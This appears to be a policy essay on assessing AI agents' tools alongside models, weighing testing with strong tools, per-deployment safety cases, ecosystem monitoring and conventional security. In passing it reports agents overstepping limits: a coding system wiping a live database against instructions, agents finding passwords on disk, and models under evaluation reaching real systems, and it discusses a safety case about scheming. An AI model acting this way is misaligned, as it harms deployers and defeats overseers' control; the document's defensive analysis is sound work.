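If all five premises hold, risk assessors should cover the tools a model can reach and repeat the assessment when those tools change materially. A more limited assessment can still be useful if some premises fail. For example, if tools matter but rarely change, one good test with tools before release would be enough. But even a cheap assessment is worth paying for only if its results sometimes change a decision.

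### Harm depends on the whole system

Few people now dispute this in general terms. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that the capabilities and risks of powerful AI systems increasingly come from scaffolding and computing power as well as the underlying models. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) wants evaluators to consider the tools, data and outside systems an agent can access and the actions it may take, along with how the model behaves.

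A stronger version appears in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be answered without context. A phishing email, for example, may only tell the recipient to open a link before a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse ordinary marketing too.

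Some dangers come from the model itself, wherever people use it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay is mostly about misuse, concede that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. A model that resists injection is safer in nearly any product. The premise still holds if it means only that the model is one cause of harm among several.

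Safety documents don't always make clear which system they cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolding, memory and tools. A reader therefore can't know whether the argument still applies after someone gives the model a shell.

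### Tools make a large enough difference

Tools can raise test scores a lot, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more harm. The DeepMind reviewers offer better evidence from two accidents that didn't involve AI agents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required cunning or unusual skill. The reviewers attribute the damage to "access to a privileged operational pathway" and the failure of ordinary controls. A mediocre agent with the same access could presumably do similar damage.

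Someone might reply that a capable model with a shell can build any tool it lacks. It can write a program that operates a browser, for example, so testing it with a shell should cover nearly every tool it is given later.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, supplied useful terms for this in 2023. A system's contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with its current affordances. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining further affordances by its own efforts. Its absolute capabilities are what it could do with any affordances at all. For example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it could browse the web, it could find a calculator. In set notation:

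contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

The objection is, in effect, that a shell makes the reachable set almost as large as the absolute set, so a new tool can add little.

An agent with a shell can write most of the software it needs, including a program that operates a browser, but it can't create its own login to the company's bank account. It may find a password on the disk, as some agents have, but that depends on what people left there. A laboratory's test machine also lacks the sessions that a customer's employees have open, so a shell test there measures a model's skill well but shows little about what the model could use that skill on.

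A ready-made tool can matter even when the agent could have built one, because it saves effort and the agent may be more likely to use it. *MCP-Eco* (2026), which describes a dataset of MCP servers and the projects that use them, points out that a model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, so the quality of a description can change what the agent does.

The case for focusing on the model used to be stronger. In 2023, when AI companies were writing their first policies on dangerous capabilities, one defense of model testing was that scaffolding usually added little compared with training a larger model, though evaluators should still use the best scaffolding they had. Evaluators could also test directly for skills that make scaffolding more effective, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors. Once a model had such a skill, its developer could restrict it to settings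 with scaffolding that had already been tested.

The proposed restriction still makes sense, although the claim about small gains is outdated. Coding agents now routinely correct their own errors, and companies sell them to customers who can attach almost any tool. The 2023 argument therefore implies that tools should be getting much more attention now than they were then.

### Tools change after the assessment

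Traditional safety cases rely on a system with known boundaries and a fairly stable design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems don't fit this pattern, because their risks shift with fine-tuning, scaffolding and deployment setting. By Stein's count, the number of public MCP tools grew about 36-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, so a list made at the start of that period would have been nearly useless by the end.

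Good records only partly solve the problem. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that logs of an agent's past behavior can predict its future risk only if everything outside the planned change stays the same. If a supplier changes a tool without announcing it, even detailed logs may describe a system the organization no longer runs.

The best objection is that models change quickly too. Leading companies release new models every few months, and each new round of tests can include any tools that have appeared since the last one. With a separate process for tools, testers might have more paperwork and find few additional risks.

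For small changes, waiting for the next model is probably sensible. But older models stay in use after their successors arrive, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Evaluators who test the new model may also never retest the old one. Google announced its connection to signed-in browsers in December 2025 and released the stable version of the package in May 2026. A model tested in November 2025 could have been in use for half a year with access that its evaluators had never tried.

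Developers could have anticipated this, since people had for some time been asking agents to do tasks that require a login. A developer that tests early with dummy accounts needs fewer reassessments later. The premise is therefore weaker for predictable tools and stronger for changes to default settings, which a tool's maker can make overnight.

### The cost of assessing them

Tools can be combined in too many ways to assess every combination. A set of n tools has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so an agent with 20 tools has 1,048,575 combinations. The tools in Stein's dataset form about 15.7 billion pairs.

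But evaluators can group tools by the kind of access they give, as the Singapore framework does, instead of testing combinations of named products. Replacing one weather tool with another then probably wouldn't need a new test. Suppose there are six kinds of access: reading private data, reading strangers' text, running code, changing records, sending information out and spending money. That leaves 63 combinations, many of them uninteresting. An agent that can read strangers' text, read private data and send information out deserves a test, because a stranger could use it to steal the data.

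Grouping tools by kind loses some information, because two tools of the same kind can behave differently if one has a misleading description or a bug. Evaluators would still have to test a sample of real products. They could also miss an indirect route out of an agent's sandbox, such as an automated pipeline that carries the agent's code outside.

Even 63 tests would be too many if each were a full review. The DeepMind review, which covered one existing argument about one kind of risk, took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Reassessing a model after a tool change should take much less work, because the evaluator only needs to learn what the new access adds.

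Zhao and colleagues give some evidence that partial reassessment can work. They studied what would happen if a coding agent in a sandbox worked under a stricter rule that refused risky commands and let the agent try again. They couldn't tell from a log of 7,200 earlier runs whether either of two such rules was acceptable, because it contained no refusals and so didn't show how the agent would react to one. They then reran only the cases each rule would have blocked, starting from saved copies of the sandbox. This led to the same decisions as a live test, with half as many calls to the agent.

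That saving doesn't include the resources used to produce the log. The saving would also probably be smaller for a new tool. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt, so adding one could change the agent's behavior from its first step and make most of the old runs unusable.

Lu points out that testing can also harm organizations that didn't train, test or host the model, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. Lu's remedies include nesting containment layers and preparing a coordinated shutdown. These precautions cost money, and the need for them grows with the power of the tools being tested. The premise about cost therefore holds for targeted tests of a few important kinds of access, but it would fail if every change required a new full evaluation.

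### Whether the results change a decision

General tools such as the shell are so widespread that no test result will lead to their removal. Stein explains why they are also hard to restrict. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, so a company can easily decide whether to allow it. A browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware, and blocking the tool would block both.

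Instead of banning a tool, however, a company can decide which account an agent's shell runs under, which options are on by default and when a person has to approve an action. Stein suggests that permissions could depend on what an agent is using a general tool for, and that large transfers or legal registrations could require a person to prove their identity. These measures wouldn't restrain a criminal who runs the harness. In that case, an assessment can mostly help the model's provider decide whom to serve and potential victims decide what to defend.

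A rough calculation shows why access can change a decision when the model hasn't changed. If attackers make N attempts at prompt injection, each with probability p of success and an average loss of L per success, then:

expected loss = N × p × L

If p is 0.09%, the average in the outside test Anthropic commissioned of its models, a company should expect 0.9 successes in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 59%. If, to use invented figures, a success costs $200 in a signed-out browser and $100,000 in one signed in to the company's accounts, the expected loss is $180 in the first browser and $90,000 in the second. The model's score on an injection test would be the same in both cases, so the company couldn't choose the right browser from that score alone.

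The premise is weaker for decisions about whether to release a model, because those often concern much larger harms. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Access to one company's email will rarely lead to that, so a reassessment would often leave the release decision unchanged. OpenAI's newer governance framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The CrowdStrike failure would have met it, since estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were $2 billion or more.

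The definition of loss of control can also affect the decision. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) considers a coding system that wiped a company's live database after being told not to change anything. This arguably counts as loss of control under the EU Code, which covers losing the ability to reliably direct a model, but it doesn't count under the International AI Safety Report, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A company that used only the stricter definition could find this behavior in a test and leave its loss-of-control rating unchanged.

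### Four positions in their best form

People who accept most of the premises still disagree about what to do.

One option is to test the model with the strongest tools available, which is appealing partly because one thorough test could replace thousands. Let C(M, A) be everything model M can do with affordances A. If adding affordances never removes a capability, then C(M, A) ⊆ C(M, A′) whenever A ⊆ A′. A model that can't do anything dangerous with a very powerful set of tools would then also be safe with any subset of them. The EU Code's rules on elicitation and OpenAI's policy of treating test results as a lower bound both lean toward this approach.

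A capability test works best for models that pass. Once a model has shown it can break into a well-defended network, the test no longer helps decide which of its uses are acceptable. Nobody stops selling a coding model to web designers because it could attack a company if someone gave it the means. The test also can't cover tools that don't exist yet.

Another option is to assess each deployment. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering works this way. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety. Research on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", because it examines what a model might do apart from any particular use.

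*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example in which a company, RobotCorp, uses Gemini 2.5 to write and submit software changes. RobotCorp's safety case covers the model together with the company's own scaffolding and permissions, not the model as Google supplies it. The system description should also record how the system can change while the safety claim is in force, so that adding a tool would prompt someone to check whether the claim still holds.

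Assessing each deployment uses the best information, because only the customer knows what the agent can reach. It is also expensive, and a business with five employees isn't going to write a safety case. The Carnegie Endowment warns that regulating uses can be more burdensome than regulating models, partly because compliance costs discourage adoption.

Stein and the *MCP-Eco* project offer a third approach, monitoring the whole tool ecosystem, which can give early warning. For example, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own products in April and August 2025. *MCP-Eco* goes beyond download counts by reading the configuration files of public projects to see which servers they declare. Stein recommends tool monitoring for early, exploratory questions, followed by surveys, interviews and usage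 data. Monitoring can suggest which tools to examine, but a popular tool isn't necessarily dangerous.

The last position, which has many supporters, is to rely on conventional security. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 responses to it and found that the most common position was to extend existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, held this position, among others. Cybersecurity Dive quotes similar advice from TechNet, a technology trade association.

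This position is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do. Several respondents wanted at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. Telling the model to be careful is only guidance, whereas "a tool that cannot delete records is a boundary," as Stephan Schwab, a software consultant, writes in Caimito Agile Life's *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (2026).

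A new kind of assessment may seem redundant if ordinary security practice already covers permissions. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because most of the remedies that work, such as narrow accounts and sandboxes, are old ideas. A company that already applies them well has much less to learn from reassessing a model.

But Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorized agent that causes harm, since nobody has broken in. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adapting for agents. Security teams also decide how much access to give based partly on how far they trust whoever will use it. For an agent, the evidence for that trust has to come from tests of how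 the model behaves with similar access.

### The same model with a new way into the browser

Suppose a developer tests its model with a popular browser tool that always starts signed out. A few months later, the model's weights haven't changed, but the tool's maker has added an option to connect to the user's open browser, with access to every account signed in there. Google added a similar option, called auto-connect, although it is off by default and Chrome asks the user to approve each connection.

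The four positions would handle the change differently:

| Position | Who reassesses | What they measure | What they could decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test with the strongest tools | The model's developer | How often the model follows planted instructions, or goes beyond its task, in a browser signed in to dummy accounts | Change nothing, train the model further, add monitoring or block the option in the developer's own harness |
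| Assess each deployment | The company using the agent | Which accounts employees have open and what the agent could do in each without approval | Forbid the option, require test accounts or allow it for a few people |
| Monitor the ecosystem | A government institute or independent researchers | How many people install the new version and turn the option on | Warn users, ask the tool's maker for data or choose which models to test first |
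| Rely on conventional security | The company's security team | Whether browser settings, account permissions and logs would limit the damage from a misused session | Disable remote debugging or require a separate browser profile |

The security team can act fastest because it can turn off remote debugging the same day, without knowing which model anyone uses. However, some web developers would lose an option they need.

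The developer may not need to do anything. If the autumn tests already included a browser signed in to dummy accounts, the results still apply, which is an advantage of testing with more access than current products offer. If they didn't, the developer could run the same tasks with the same model in a browser with signed-in accounts and in one without. The rate of successful injections might barely change, but an agent that can see an inbox might behave in ways the autumn tests couldn't have revealed, such as searching it for a missing password.

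Researchers who monitor tools could get a partial count fairly easily, because users turn on Google's option in a configuration file and *MCP-Eco* already reads such files in public projects. The count would miss private laptops, where most signed-in browsers probably are.

Everyone involved could easily skip reassessment. The developer can say that its model is unchanged, the tool's maker that the option is off by default, and the customer that both companies must have checked. A clear trigger would help, and the best one is probably giving the agent a new kind of authority, such as access to existing accounts, money or live systems. Access to signed-in sessions would qualify, but a faster way to click a button wouldn't. A periodic review, like the EU Code's six-month update, would still be needed to catch access that grows gradually.

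### Who should do what

Assessing tools alongside models could let a model's developer escape blame, because when harm depends on the whole system, each party can blame another. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people like to treat safety as a property of models partly because it makes accountability simple, since a company is then liable only if its model's safety guarantees fail.

Schwab's essay responds to incidents in which models under evaluation reached real systems. It stresses that a model gets its tools from software that people install and configure. That is correct, but in those incidents the people worked for AI companies, and examining the tools doesn't excuse a developer that supplied them. Anthropic had left internet access open by mistake, and OpenAI was running research models with reduced safeguards.

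Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle for dividing responsibility, the "least cost avoider", which places liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Different parties can prevent different things, so one party's failure needn't excuse another's.

Model developers are in the best position to study how a model behaves, so they should test it with strong tools and realistic accounts. They should also publish which tools and permissions the tests included, so that customers can tell when the results no longer apply. The DeepMind reviewers similarly ask for a statement of how long a safety case remains valid and what behavior would invalidate it. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to update its assessments if new integrations raise the risk. The framework applies to covered models OpenAI has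 released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. But the company can only respond to integrations it knows about.

Tool makers know about a change before anyone else, so they should leave powerful access off by default, let users grant only part of it, and say plainly in the release notes what else an agent can now reach. Google has done much of this by defaulting to a fresh browser and warning about signed-in sessions, but a user who connects a personal browser still shares the whole profile by default. Tool makers can't reasonably be expected to test every model, but it seems fair to ask them to try a few popular ones before a major change in access.

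Deployers choose the accounts an agent uses, so they should limit what those accounts can do, keep logs and decide which actions need a person's approval. A bank can do this thoroughly, but a small business will mostly accept the defaults, so tool makers have more responsibility for small customers than for large ones. The trade group ACT warned NIST that guidance written with giant companies in mind could lock out small developers, according to Wallsten and Lam.

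Governments can do work that no single company has much reason to pay for, such as monitoring the ecosystem and collecting incident reports from competing companies. Respondents to NIST's request also wanted implementation guidance and standards. NIST has started an initiative that supports industry standards for agents, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) prioritizes developing and codifying best practices for managing the risks of agents, which suggests good practice isn't settled yet.

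That is a reason for governments to start with modest requirements. Wallsten and Lam expect that a voluntary NIST standard could become the benchmark in negligence lawsuits, government purchasing and insurance, leaving companies little choice but to follow it. A rule that required a full evaluation after every tool change would be expensive and hard to undo. Requiring tool makers to announce new kinds of access would cost very little, and developers and deployers need that notice to reassess the change.
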